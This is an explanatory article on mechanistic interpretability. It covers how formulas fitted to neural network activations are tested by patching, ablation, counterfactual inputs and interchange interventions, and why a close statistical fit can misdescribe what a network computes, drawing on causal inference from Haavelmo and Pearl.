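# Testing formulas extracted from neural network activations by intervention

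## What does it mean to extract a formula from activations and test it by intervention?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output by computing a very large number of intermediate values, called activations. Researchers sometimes find a compact mathematical formula that closely reproduces some of these activations. Such a formula is attractive because a person can read it, unlike the millions or billions of parameters behind the activations. Proposing it as an explanation of the network means claiming that the network computes this formula or something equivalent. That claim can be false even if the formula matches every recorded value. Researchers test it by intervening, which means they change an activation during a run, or build an unusual input, and check whether the network then behaves as the formula predicts. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability,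 the branch of AI research that tries to identify the internal mechanisms that produce a network's outputs.

### Activations, layers and logits

Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, define a component of a network as any part that takes in a signal, processes it and outputs an activation. The smallest component is the neuron, whose activation is a single number. Neurons form layers, each of which processes the output of earlier layers, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers. A larger component, such as a whole layer, outputs a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers.

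Large language models are mostly transformers, a type of network that handles text as a row of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks). At every layer a transformer holds one vector for each token. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, studied seven language models in which these vectors had between 1,600 and 5,376 entries. A layer adds to the vector it receives and does not overwrite it, and the running total is the residual stream. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write the step from one layer to the next, for a given token, as

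h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h(l) is the residual stream after layer l, a(l) is the output of that layer's attention and m(l) the output of its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Attention carries information from one token to another. The MLP works at each token separately, and *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) gives a useful picture of what its neurons do: each compares the incoming vector with a fixed pattern, takes on an activation that depends on the match, and adds to the residual stream a second fixed vector multiplied by that activation.

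After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token the model might produce next. The higher a token's logit relative to the others, the higher the probability the model assigns to it.

A single neuron often stands for more than one thing. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) give the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. The leading hypothesis they describe is that networks represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over an overlapping combination of neurons. This is one reason to fit formulas to whole vectors, or to chosen directions within them, as well as to individual neurons.

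### How researchers obtain a formula

The older and simpler way is to propose a form and let the data settle the constants. A researcher who suspects a straight line writes y = c₁ + c₂x, and regression finds the c₁ and c₂ that make the squared differences between formula and data as small as possible. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of variance explained:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

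A perfect formula scores 1, and a formula no better than always guessing the average scores 0. Kantamneni and Tegmark noticed that the activations that encode numbers in language models contained both a linear trend and repeating patterns, so they chose a helix and fitted it to the activations. The fit determined only the helix's coefficients, and another shape might have fitted equally well.

Symbolic regression searches for a formula's form as well as its constants. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes it as a search through the space of analytic expressions that tries to keep both prediction error and complexity low. His open-source program PySR stores each candidate expression as a tree whose nodes are operators, variables and constants. By default, an expression's complexity is its number of nodes, so 3.2 + x₁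 has complexity 3.

PySR searches for formulas with an evolutionary algorithm, starting with several populations of small random expressions. It draws a few expressions at random from a population and ranks them by fitness. It selects the best with a set probability; otherwise it removes that expression from the draw and considers the next best with the same probability. It then copies the selected expression and alters the copy, for instance by changing an operator or adding a branch, or it crosses two expressions by exchanging branches between them. The new expression replaces the oldest one in the population, regardless of fitness, which keeps the population from settling too early on one form. After many rounds, PySR simplifies the expressions algebraically, tunes their constants with a conventional optimiser, moves some of them to other populations, and repeats the cycle.

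What comes out is a list with the most accurate expression found at each level of complexity. Somebody still has to choose from it. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, a software package that applies PySR to the parts of neural networks, choose the expression with the highest value of

score = − log(error / error of next simpler expression) / (increase in complexity)

Suppose the error falls from 0.10 to 0.01 as complexity goes from 5 to 7, and then only to 0.009 at complexity 11. The seven-node expression scores about 1.15 and the eleven-node one about 0.03, so the rule picks the seven-node expression. This is a sensible way to find a readable formula, but the score doesn't depend on how the network computes its numbers, and that computation may not be short.

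### What goes into a formula and what comes out

Some formulas give an activation from a property of the input. McCoy and colleagues offer a recent example in a method they call DISCOVER. They treat an input as a set of fillers, each paired with a role: in the list Q M Z the fillers are the letters and the roles are their positions. Each filler i has a vector fᵢ and its role a vector rᵢ, and the formula for the network's encoding of the whole list is

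E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The sign ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, giving a grid of numbers for each letter and its position. The formula adds up the grids, then reshapes the sum with a matrix W and an offset b. Training finds the vectors, W and b that bring E closest to the network's real activations. The trained formula takes only the list as input. The number helix is a similar kind of formula that takes a number's value as input.

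Other formulas give a component's output from that component's input. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, trained graph networks to predict how simulated particles accelerate. In a graph network one component, the message function, takes in the properties of two particles and puts out a vector, the message; the network adds up all the messages that reach a particle and passes the sum to a further component. The team recorded the inputs of the message function along with the most significant entry of its output. For particles in three dimensions under an inverse-square force, symbolic regression returned

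message ≈ (0.021 Δx m₂ − 0.077 Δy m₂) / r³

where Δx and Δy are distances along two axes, r is the full distance and m₂ is the mass of the particle that sends the message. Dividing a displacement by r³ is how an inverse-square force looks when written out by axis, so the expression has the shape of the law in the simulation. SymTorch applies the same procedure to the MLP layers of a language model.

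A formula can also give the model's answer from quantities inside the model. In the same work, Cranmer and colleagues trained a network to predict how much excess matter surrounds a halo, a clump of dark matter, from the properties of neighbouring halos. Their formula for the answer was

excess = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M)

where M is the halo's mass, the C's are constants, and e is the sum of the messages from its neighbours. An experimenter can change M by feeding in a different halo. The sum e exists only while the network runs, and to vary it while leaving everything else alone, the experimenter has to reach inside.

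### Formula extraction before 2025

Symbolic regression was used on data about the world before it was applied to networks. Cranmer traces it to the 1970s and 1980s, when programs such as BACON recovered simple physical laws from idealised data, and then through genetic algorithms to Eureqa, a user-friendly tool that made the method practical on noisy measurements. By 2019, McCoy and a partly different group had introduced DISCOVER for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time. In that work, the researchers supplied the form of the formula themselves instead of searching over expressions.

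The 2020 work on graph networks applied symbolic regression to the network's internal activations, partly for a practical reason. The computation a search needs grows exponentially with the number of variables. If a law combines two unknown functions, and each has a billion candidates, a search for both at once has to consider 10¹⁸ combinations, whereas two separate searches consider two billion candidates in all. A network that learns the two functions in separate components makes separate searches possible. Forcing the network's messages to be compact helped a great deal. For the two-dimensional inverse-square force, a combination of the true force components explained almost none of the variance in the messages of an unconstrained network (R² of 0.004), but nearly all of it (0.990) when training penalised large messages. But the penalty didn't help with charged particles in two dimensions,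 where R² was 0.016 without it and 0.004 with it.

In *Exploring Hidden Semantics in Neural Networks with Symbolic Regression*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2022) sought one expression for each layer, using a method called SRNet. They assumed that all the neurons in a layer share a single function of the previous layer's output and differ only in a weight and an offset. They tried the method on seventeen small networks, most of them with two or three hidden layers of three to five neurons. The search rewarded expressions that matched the recorded output of each layer and of the whole network. For networks that classify inputs, they judged the training data too sparse to locate the boundaries between classes, so they sampled new points near those boundaries. This widened the range of inputs, but they still compared the formulas with recorded values.

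Cranmer and colleagues withheld the 20% of halos with the greatest excess of matter, trained the network on the rest, and extracted a formula. On the withheld halos, the network's average error rose from 0.063 to 0.142, while the formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. The formula generalised better than the network it came from, which is useful to a cosmologist. But it was less successful as a description of the network, since the two must have given different answers on those halos for their errors to differ. The team had also refitted the formula's constants to the simulation data, which pulls it further from the network. A formula's accuracy about the world is therefore separate from its accuracy about the network, and only the latter matters to someone who wants to know what the network computes.

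### Changing something on purpose

An intervention sets an activation to a chosen value during a run and lets the rest of the network compute from there. In activation patching, the chosen value comes from another run or from a formula. Cirillo and colleagues patched a network that classifies sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's frequencies over time. They ran the network on the sound of a vacuum cleaner and stored its activations. Then they ran it on the sound of rain, replacing the output of one early MLP with the stored output. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, enough to change the network's classification. This increase, called the logit difference, measures how much that one activation matters to that answer.

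Ablation removes the information in an activation, commonly by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the output barely changes, either the network did not need that activation for the task or another part of the network compensated for its removal.

Patching becomes a test of a formula when the formula supplies the value. McCoy and colleagues trained ten small recurrent networks to reverse lists of letters. Each network has an encoder that packs the list into one vector and a decoder that unpacks it in reverse. They threw away the encoder's vector and gave the decoder the formula's. With roles that record a letter's position from both ends, the decoder produced the entire correct list in at least 99.98% of test cases in every one of the ten networks. The formula also makes predictions about edits. If roles are positions from the left, then

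E(Q M Z) − E(Q S) + E(V S) = E(V M Z)

because the subtraction removes Q from first place and the addition puts V there, while S cancels out. In language models, the group made an edit that moved "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer inside the encoding of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the model then behaved as if it had read the altered sentence.

McCoy and colleagues note that such a success shows that the formula captures the information the decoder needs, but not that the network holds everything the formula contains. For example, a formula that uses positions counted from both ends can match a network that counts from only one end.

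The remaining tool changes the network's input and leaves the network itself unchanged. A counterfactual input is constructed to separate quantities that usually vary together. If every list in the experiment had six letters, the second letter from the left would always be the fifth from the right, and formulas that count from either end would fit equally well. A five-letter list distinguishes them, because its second letter from the left is the fourth from the right. The real lists had one to six letters, and for the reversing networks the formula that counts from the right did nearly as well as the two-ended one, while the formula that counts from the left did badly.

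All of these methods test whether a formula still predicts the activations and outputs after someone deliberately changes something. Testing on held-out data, the standard safeguard in statistics, cannot show this. It shows only whether a formula fitted to some examples has captured accidents of those examples. The held-out examples are also natural data from the same source, so whatever varied together in the first set varies together in the second. For example, the two ways of counting would fit equally well even on a million new six-letter lists.

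Held-out data also can't show whether the model uses the information a formula describes, since an activation can contain information that no later component uses. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) raises this problem about probing, the practice of training a small classifier to read a property off the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the property, but it can't distinguish what the model uses from what merely correlates. The same is true of a formula with an R² of 0.99 on unseen text, so testing whether the model uses that information requires changing the activation and observing the output.

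## Why can a formula that fits the data misdescribe the network?

A fitted formula describes which values occur together, but the network may not compute one from the other. Statistical notation distinguishes these two relationships. Let v be the formula's input and y the quantity it predicts. E[y | v = 2] is the average of y over runs in which v happens to equal 2, which a researcher can estimate by running the network on many natural inputs and averaging y over only those runs. E[y | do(v = 2)] is the average of y when the researcher sets v to 2 in every run, regardless of the input.

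Regression on natural data estimates E[y | v], but a claim that the network computes y from v is about E[y | do(v)]. The two can differ greatly. For example, a barometer's reading predicts rain quite well, but moving its needle by hand does not affect whether it rains.

### What a fitted slope contains

Suppose a network computes y from two internal quantities,

y = β₁v₁ + β₂v₂

so that raising v₁ by one unit while v₂ stays put raises y by β₁. A researcher who knows nothing of v₂ records v₁ and y and fits a straight line with slope s. Least squares picks the s that makes the variance of the leftover error, y − s·v₁, as small as possible. That variance is

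Var(y) − 2s·Cov(v₁, y) + s²·Var(v₁)

where Cov, the covariance, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s = Cov(v₁, y)/Var(v₁). Now put in the network's real computation for y. Cov(v₁, β₁v₁ + β₂v₂) equals β₁Var(v₁) + β₂Cov(v₁, v₂), and dividing by Var(v₁) leaves

s = β₁ + β₂ · Cov(v₁, v₂)/Var(v₁)

Statisticians call the last term omitted-variable bias. The ratio in it is the slope for predicting v₂ from v₁. The fitted coefficient on v₁ therefore includes v₁'s own effect plus whatever part of v₂'s effect can be predicted from v₁. The bias disappears if v₂ has no effect on y, or if v₁ and v₂ are uncorrelated.

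The fit gives no warning of any of this. If ρ is the correlation between v₁ and v₂, the line's R² is

R² = 1 − β₂² · Var(v₂) · (1 − ρ²)/Var(y)

and as ρ approaches 1 the subtracted term goes to zero. The entanglement that corrupts the slope is the same thing that makes the line fit well, so an R² of 0.99 on a formula with a missing input is no comfort at all.

### Four networks that a good fit misdescribes

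Suppose a network reads a number u from its input, where u follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The network stores a slightly noisy copy, v = u + 0.1·noise, where the noise is also standard normal and independent of u. It doesn't use v for anything, and computes its answer, y = 2u, directly from u. A researcher who records v and y finds a slope of 2/1.01, about 1.98, and an R² of 0.99, as if the network doubled v. If the researcher sets v to 3, the formula predicts that y will be 5.94, but y doesn't change. E[y | v] is 1.98v, while E[y | do(v)] is 0 for every v, because y still depends only on u, which averages 0. In the slope equation, β₁ is 0 and the whole fitted slope comes from u, which plays the role of the weather in the barometer example. This can easily happen in a transformer, because the residual stream can hold the same information in several places at once.

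A formula can also include a real cause but get its strength wrong. Let y = u₁ + u₂, where u₁ and u₂ each have variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.95 because of an earlier part of the network. A line fitted to u₁ alone has a slope of 1 + 0.95 = 1.95 and an R² of 0.975, but raising u₁ by 1 while leaving u₂ unchanged raises y by only 1. A researcher who tested only whether u₁ affects y would find that it does, and might stop there with a formula that overstates the effect almost twofold. The test has to compare the size of the change in y with the size the formula predicts.

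The recorded values in this example would look exactly the same if the network computed u₂ from u₁, say as 0.95·u₁ plus an independent term. Setting u₁ would then also change u₂, and y would rise by 1.95, as the fitted slope predicts. The slope would be correct for the total effect of u₁ but wrong for its effect with u₂ held fixed. Researchers can't distinguish these two networks from recorded values of u₁, u₂ and y, and if they report "the effect of u₁", they should specify which effect they mean.

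Exact dependence is worse. Suppose v₂ = v₁² on every natural input. Then y = v₂ and y = v₁² both fit perfectly, and so does every mixture

y = w·v₂ + (1 − w)·v₁²

for any weight w. Regression has no grounds for preferring one. At v₁ = 2, where v₂ is naturally 4, the researcher can set v₂ to 9. The formula y = v₂ then predicts 9, the formula y = v₁² predicts 4, and the mixture predicts 4 + 5w, so the result shows the weight directly. Changing v₁ would be a poor choice of experiment. If the network computes v₂ from v₁, setting v₁ to 3 turns v₂ into 9 on its own and all the formulas predict 9. The informative experiment needs v₁ = 2 together with v₂ = 9, which is an off-distribution state, one that no natural input produces. Networks trained on group multiplication, for which researchers have proposed rival algorithms, show that competing formulas for one network are a practical problem too.

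In the last example, the formula reverses cause and effect. Let y be standard normal, and let the network compute v from it as v = y + 0.1·noise. Predicting y from v with a linear fit gives a slope of 0.99 and an R² of 0.99, but setting v does not change y, which the network had already computed. In principle, layer order guards against this mistake, since a later layer cannot change an earlier one within a single pass. Symbolic regression, however, receives only a table of columns and a choice of which column to predict, not the layer order. The protection also weakens in recurrent networks and in language models that read their own output, because y at one step can affect v at the next.

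### When regression gets it right

Regression recovers the causal relation when the formula's form can express it and the inputs vary separately enough to distinguish their effects. Everything else that affects y must also be unrelated to the inputs, and y must not feed back into them. The surest way to meet these conditions is to set v at random. Then no earlier quantity can influence v, v is uncorrelated with everything the formula omits, and an ordinary regression on the resulting data estimates E[y | do(v)].

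If a researcher records everything that enters a component, as *Explaining the Explainer* and similar work can do with a transformer's parts, no outside cause of the component's output is missing, but the recorded inputs can still depend on one another. In the particle simulations of Cranmer and colleagues, for example, the distance r is always the square root of the summed squares of the displacements along the axes. A formula that uses r and one that uses that square root in its place therefore agree on every simulated pair of particles, and no recording can show whether the network represents r as a separate quantity.

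More natural data would not have corrected any of the four formulas above, because a larger sample reduces random error, which was not the problem. In the example with the noisy copy, the true effect of v is zero, but the estimated slope is 1.980, with a standard error of about 0.2/√n for n recorded runs. Going from ten thousand runs to a million reduces the standard error from 0.002 to 0.0002, but the estimate stays close to 1.980.

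Recording more quantities can help where recording more runs cannot. With both u and v in the table, regression gives u a slope of 2 and v a slope of 0. With both u₁ and u₂ recorded, it gives each a slope of 1. If y also contains noise, however, their correlation of 0.95 means it takes about ten times as many runs to reach the same precision as with uncorrelated inputs. The factor is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation, so a correlation of 0.999 requires about 500 times as many runs, and at exactly 1 no number is enough. This limit is particularly relevant to neural networks because, apart from any deliberate randomness, every activation is an exact function of the input and every later activation is an exact function of earlier ones. A researcher who keeps adding columns will therefore keep running into exact or nearly exact dependence. Extra columns also don't show which quantities are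 computed from which.

### Haavelmo and Pearl

Economists faced this problem long before researchers had neural networks to examine. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Haavelmo (1944) described the economist as "a rather passive observer" who usually works with figures collected for some other purpose. He compared this with trying to verify the law of falling bodies in a vacuum by dropping stones through air. A physicist would discard such measurements and make better ones, but an economist often has to use them.

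Haavelmo defined a theoretical model as a restriction on how a set of variables can vary together. Such a restriction has practical meaning only when the theorist also describes an experiment, at least an imaginable one, that would measure the real quantities. Naming the variables "price" and "consumption" is not enough. He also required that the rule of measurement treat each variable separately and not assume the relation under test. The same requirement applies to extracted formulas. A researcher who fills the column for v₂ by squaring v₁, instead of reading v₂ from the network, violates it, and the data will then fit v₂ = v₁² whatever the network computes.

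The sharper point about interventions comes from an article Haavelmo published in 1943. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, reconstructs it from a pair of equations in which each variable affects the other:

y = ax + ε₁
x = by + ε₂

The ε's stand for outside influences. Haavelmo showed that ax is not the average of y for a given observed x. If a and b are both 0.5 and the outside influences are independent with equal variance, regressing y on x gives a slope of

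(a + b)/(1 + b²) = 0.8

and not 0.5. What, then, does a mean? Haavelmo's answer was to consider "a problem of government planning" in place of passive prediction. In Pearl's notation, a is the slope of E[y | do(x)], the change in y per unit of x when somebody controls x.

Haavelmo also showed how to calculate the effect of an intervention, using the example of a government that adjusts its spending to hold national income at a chosen level. To work out what happens to consumption, he changed only the equation for income and left the equations for consumption and private investment as they were. Pearl traces this idea from Haavelmo to Strotz and Wold, who deleted the controlled variable's equation altogether in 1960, and then to his own do-operator, which made this deletion a formal operation in the 1990s. For a model M and a particular case u, the value y would have had if x had been different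 is defined as the solution for y when a constant replaces the equation for x and everything else about u stays the same. Activation patching applies this definition almost literally. The network is M, the text it reads is u, and overwriting an activation replaces the computation that would have set it.

Researchers took decades to settle on this way of reading equations. Pearl recounts a 1992 dispute in which the economist Arthur Goldberger held that ax is the expected value of y if x were fixed. The statistician Nanny Wermuth replied that the coefficient a cannot mean this, because ax differs from the average of y given x. Pearl thinks both were right, because the coefficient has a clear meaning as the result of an experiment but none as a property of the joint distribution of x and y. Someone who reads 1.98 off a regression on activations and calls it the network's multiplier is treating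 a property of that distribution as the result of an experiment.

Read causally, the equation y = ax + ε₁ also implies that once x is fixed, setting any other variable in the model should not change y, because x is the only variable on the right-hand side. Pearl notes that experiments can refute this claim, and testing it is a useful complement to setting x itself. For the network with the noisy copy, the test is to hold v constant and change u. According to the formula y = 1.98v, y should stay the same, but it changes by two for every unit change in u.

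*Causal Analysis after Haavelmo* reads him differently, crediting him with separating the definition of a causal effect from its identification, which means working out whether the available data can reveal it. The effect is defined by a hypothetical model in which some inputs vary while the others stay fixed. The paper also criticises Pearl's calculus for its limits in identifying economic models. That disagreement matters to economists, who mostly cannot run the experiment. Boumans (2014), in *Haavelmo's epistemology for an inexact science*, uses Haavelmo's distinction between factual influences, which have actually been at work, and potential ones to explain why passive observation reveals little about a potential influence that has not yet shown its strength. In a network where v₂ always equals v₁², the separate effect of v₂ is such an influence.

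Neural networks are much easier to experiment on than national economies. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* that a network is a closed system under the experimenter's complete control, so the usual obstacles from unobserved causes do not arise. A researcher can run the same sentence through the same model twice and change one activation on the second run. It is still hard to find which of the network's many activations correspond to the quantities in a simple formula, especially since several quantities can share overlapping directions in activation space.

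### Information that a network holds but does not use

The noisy copy is a made-up example, but something like it occurs in trained language models. The evidence comes mostly from probes, which, like fitted formulas, establish only an association. Geiger and colleagues constructed a small network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role, which proves that this can happen. Finding out whether it happens in ordinary training requires an experiment.

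Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and made a chosen property useless for the task by holding it constant. For tense, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which the main verb of both sentences was in the past. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on equally many pairs of all tenses. They then probed both sets of networks for tense, using sentences in which it varied. For a network that adds up word vectors, the probe scored 82.2% when tense had been constant in training and 82.4% when it had varied, where guessing would score 50%. Results were similar for more elaborate recurrent networks and for the grammatical number of subjects and objects.

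Much of this information came from the word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When the team started from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense for the same simple network fell to about 61%, which was still above chance and was the same whether or not tense had varied. The automatic tense labels agreed with the probing benchmark's labels only 89% of the time, so some variation in tense probably remained.

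An artificial task in the same work avoids that weakness. The task was to determine whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter, and the team inserted the letter c at a random place in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could predict from the network's activations, well above chance, whether a string contained one. Networks with smaller internal vectors held less of this irrelevant information and did the task just as well, which suggests that networks retain it partly because they have room for it.

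In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information from a trained network, which none of those experiments did. They used BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear classifier to read a grammatical property from BERT's final vectors, then projected the vectors to remove the directions it had used. They repeated this with new classifiers until no linear classifier did noticeably better than always naming the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the resulting vectors. As a control, they removed the same number of directions at random. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly in this setting, where the word itself was visible in the input.

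| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | Same number removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Named entity type | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
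| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe finds phrase boundaries easily, yet BERT predicts words slightly better when they are removed. Part of speech is no easier to read off than entity type, but removing it lowers word-prediction accuracy far more. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between the probe's accuracy and the drop in word prediction, although six properties are too few to establish one. The control of removing random directions matters most for grammatical relations. Removing them takes 738 directions from a vector with 768 entries, which leaves almost nothing, and random removal hurts nearly as much. The drop to 7% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that BERT relies on grammatical relations.

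The result for phrase boundaries applies only to the last layer and to inputs where the word is visible. BERT may well have used the boundaries in earlier layers and simply carried them along. When the team hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal lowered it to 57.3%. A formula can therefore describe something a network uses at one layer or on one kind of input but not at another, and a single intervention can settle whether the network uses it only for the layer and kind of input tested.

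*Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studied a transformer that performs symbolic regression, which means it takes in data points and writes an equation. For each operator, such as sine or logarithm, the researchers searched for a circuit, a small set of components that is enough for the model to write that operator when all the others are ablated. Their sine circuit had 57 components. The right operator was always among the model's top three choices when they set every component outside the circuit to its average, and never when they set the circuit's own components to their averages. They then trained probes on ten components from inside each circuit and ten from outside. The probes were somewhat more accurate inside the circuits, but their accuracy was also high outside, and the difference was statistically significant only for the logarithm.

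Ten components per group is a small sample, and only 13 of the 28 circuits passed all of the study's own tests, so the lack of significance for the other operators is weak evidence that no difference exists. The high accuracy outside the circuits is more informative, because it shows that those components hold information about which operator comes next, even though the model can write the operator without them. Some of them may hold redundant copies that the intact model does use. A formula could fit their activations closely whether or not the intact model uses them, so a close fit can't distinguish the two cases.

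## Which interventions test a formula, and how is success measured?

A fitted formula splits an activation h into the part it reproduces, ĥ, and a remainder, r = h − ĥ. A researcher can test the formula by writing ĥ into the network, changing one of the formula's inputs, swapping a quantity between two runs, ablating ĥ or r, or replacing the whole component that the formula describes. These experiments test different claims, so a formula can pass one and fail another.

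### Patching in the formula's value

The most direct test is to replace h with ĥ and run the later layers, as McCoy and colleagues did when they gave a decoder the formula's encoding of a list. If the output stays the same, the later layers can produce it without r on the inputs tested.

This does not show how the network computes h. On natural data, a formula with an R² of 0.99 nearly matches h, but so does any false formula that fits equally well. If v₂ equals v₁² on every natural input, replacing v₂ with v₁² on those inputs will not change the output, whether or not the network squares anything.

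A failure is hard to interpret too, because the vector that encodes a number may also encode the number's position in the sentence, and overwriting the whole vector destroys both. A formula that explains 99% of the variance can still miss information that a later layer uses. One remedy is to change only ĥ and keep the remainder, r. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026), a study of networks that follow a state through a sequence of symbols, used regression to estimate how a first-layer attention activation varies with a running count. The researchers added a multiple of that fitted change to the real activation, leaving r unchanged. They then measured how much the network's average prediction changed while the input sequence stayed fixed.

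### Changing one input of the formula

For a formula y = f(v₁, v₂), the researcher changes v₁, computes f(new) − f(old), and compares this with the actual change in y. Agreement supports the claim that v₁ affects y by the amount the formula gives. It doesn't show whether v₁ acts directly or through v₂ unless the researcher also holds v₂ fixed, and the comparison doesn't test the rest of the formula.

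A test should check both the sign and the size of the effect a formula predicts. *Observable-Specific Validity Tests for Scientific AI* (2026) gives an example in which Z raises Y, but a common cause of both makes them move in opposite directions. A regression of Y on Z had a median R² of 0.90 and an average slope of −0.97, which predicts that raising Z by 2 lowers Y by 1.94, but doing so actually raises Y by 4.

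When a formula input is a property of the text, the researcher can change the text, though this changes many activations at once. When the input is an activation, the researcher has to find where the network holds it, which is usually along a direction in activation space. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) show how easily the search for a direction goes wrong. They looked for directions that encode a continuous quantity, moved activations along them, and measured the average squared difference between the network's output and the output that the new value should have produced. They tested two networks. The first was a small transformer that predicts sequences from a process with three hidden states, for which they could calculate the right output exactly. The second was the language model Llama-2-7B, where the quantity was a person's birth year and the output was the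 decade the model predicted.

The comparison covers three ways of finding a direction. Ordinary least squares fits the quantity as closely as possible. Ridge regression does the same with a penalty, λ, on large weights. Distributed alignment search trains the direction on the outcomes of interventions, regardless of how well it fits the quantity.

| Network | Method | Error in reading off the quantity | Error in output after intervention |
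|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Small transformer | Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Small transformer | Distributed alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | Distributed alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 |

Least squares gives the most accurate readout and the worst intervention. In Llama-2-7B its error after the intervention is the same as with no intervention at all. The explanation is the weight that regression gives to each principal direction of the activations:

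weight = covariance with the quantity / (variance along the direction + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is zero for least squares. A direction with a variance of 0.0001 and a stray covariance of 0.001 gets a weight of 10, while a direction with a variance of 1 and a solid covariance of 0.5 gets only 0.5. Setting λ/n to 0.1 changes these weights to about 0.01 and 0.45. So if nothing happens when a researcher moves activations along a least-squares direction, the direction may be at fault and the formula may be fine. The table probably flatters the other two methods a little, since Emneby and colleagues held out no data and chose λ by the same output error that they report.

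### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

An interchange intervention takes the new value from another run of the same network. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a network that adds three single-digit numbers, x + y + z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y at some location and then adds z. The researcher runs the network on 4 + 5 + 6, stores the activations at that location, and writes them into a run on 1 + 2 + 3. If the location holds x + y, the network adds 3 to the stored 4 + 5 and outputs 12. An output of 6 would mean that the network doesn't use the location, and 15 would mean that the location holds the whole sum.

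This particular pair of inputs is a weak test, because each number in 4 + 5 + 6 is larger by 3 than its counterpart in 1 + 2 + 3. A location that holds y + z would also give 12 (11 plus the original 1). Taking the stored activations from a run on 4 + 7 + 9 separates all the possibilities, assuming the network gets whatever the location lacks from elsewhere:

| What the location holds | Output with activations from 4 + 5 + 6 | Output with activations from 4 + 7 + 9 |
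|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 9 |
| y | 9 | 11 |
| z | 9 | 12 |
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 17 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 20 |

With digits from 0 to 9, there are a thousand inputs and so a million ordered pairs. If every pair gives the output the hypothesis predicts, and the same holds for the location of z, the two-step algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

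In general, causal abstraction relates a network to a smaller causal model, which has a few named variables and an equation for each. Every variable in the small model corresponds to its own set of activations, and a translation, τ, converts the values of those activations into values of the variables. The small model is a causal abstraction if

τ(network after intervention i) = small model after the matching intervention

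for every i that has a match. In other words, a researcher can intervene on the activations, let the network finish and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and carry it out in the small model, and both routes lead to the same values. The small model can be much simpler than the network, since activations that correspond to none of its variables drop out.

Quantities in a real network often share neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extends the definition to this case. In one of its examples, two neurons hold two inputs on axes tilted by 20 degrees, so swapping either neuron alone would mix the inputs. The researcher has to undo the tilt, swap one coordinate, and restore the tilt. The paper also defines a graded version of abstraction for networks that satisfy the equation only roughly. This version requires a measure of distance, a probability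 distribution over interventions, and a way to summarize the distances, such as the average. For example, a small model that rounds each number down to a multiple of ten before adding is wrong by 10 whenever the final digits carry. That happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of final digits, so the average error is 4.5.

Geiger and colleagues applied interchange interventions to two networks that judge how one sentence logically relates to another. They found part of the hypothesised tree of intermediate steps in a BERT-based network that was right about 88% of the time, and none of it in a recurrent network that was right about 46% of the time. The second result is useful evidence, because a method that found the tree in a network that cannot do the task would not be very informative.

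A successful interchange intervention shows that a location carries a quantity and that the network uses it as the hypothesis predicts. It doesn't show how the network computed the quantity. It also doesn't test any formula for how the activations encode the quantity, because the researcher copies real activations without needing to know their shape. To test the claim that a network stores numbers on a helix, a researcher has to compute activations from the helix formula and write them into the network.

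### Ablating what the formula covers and what it leaves out

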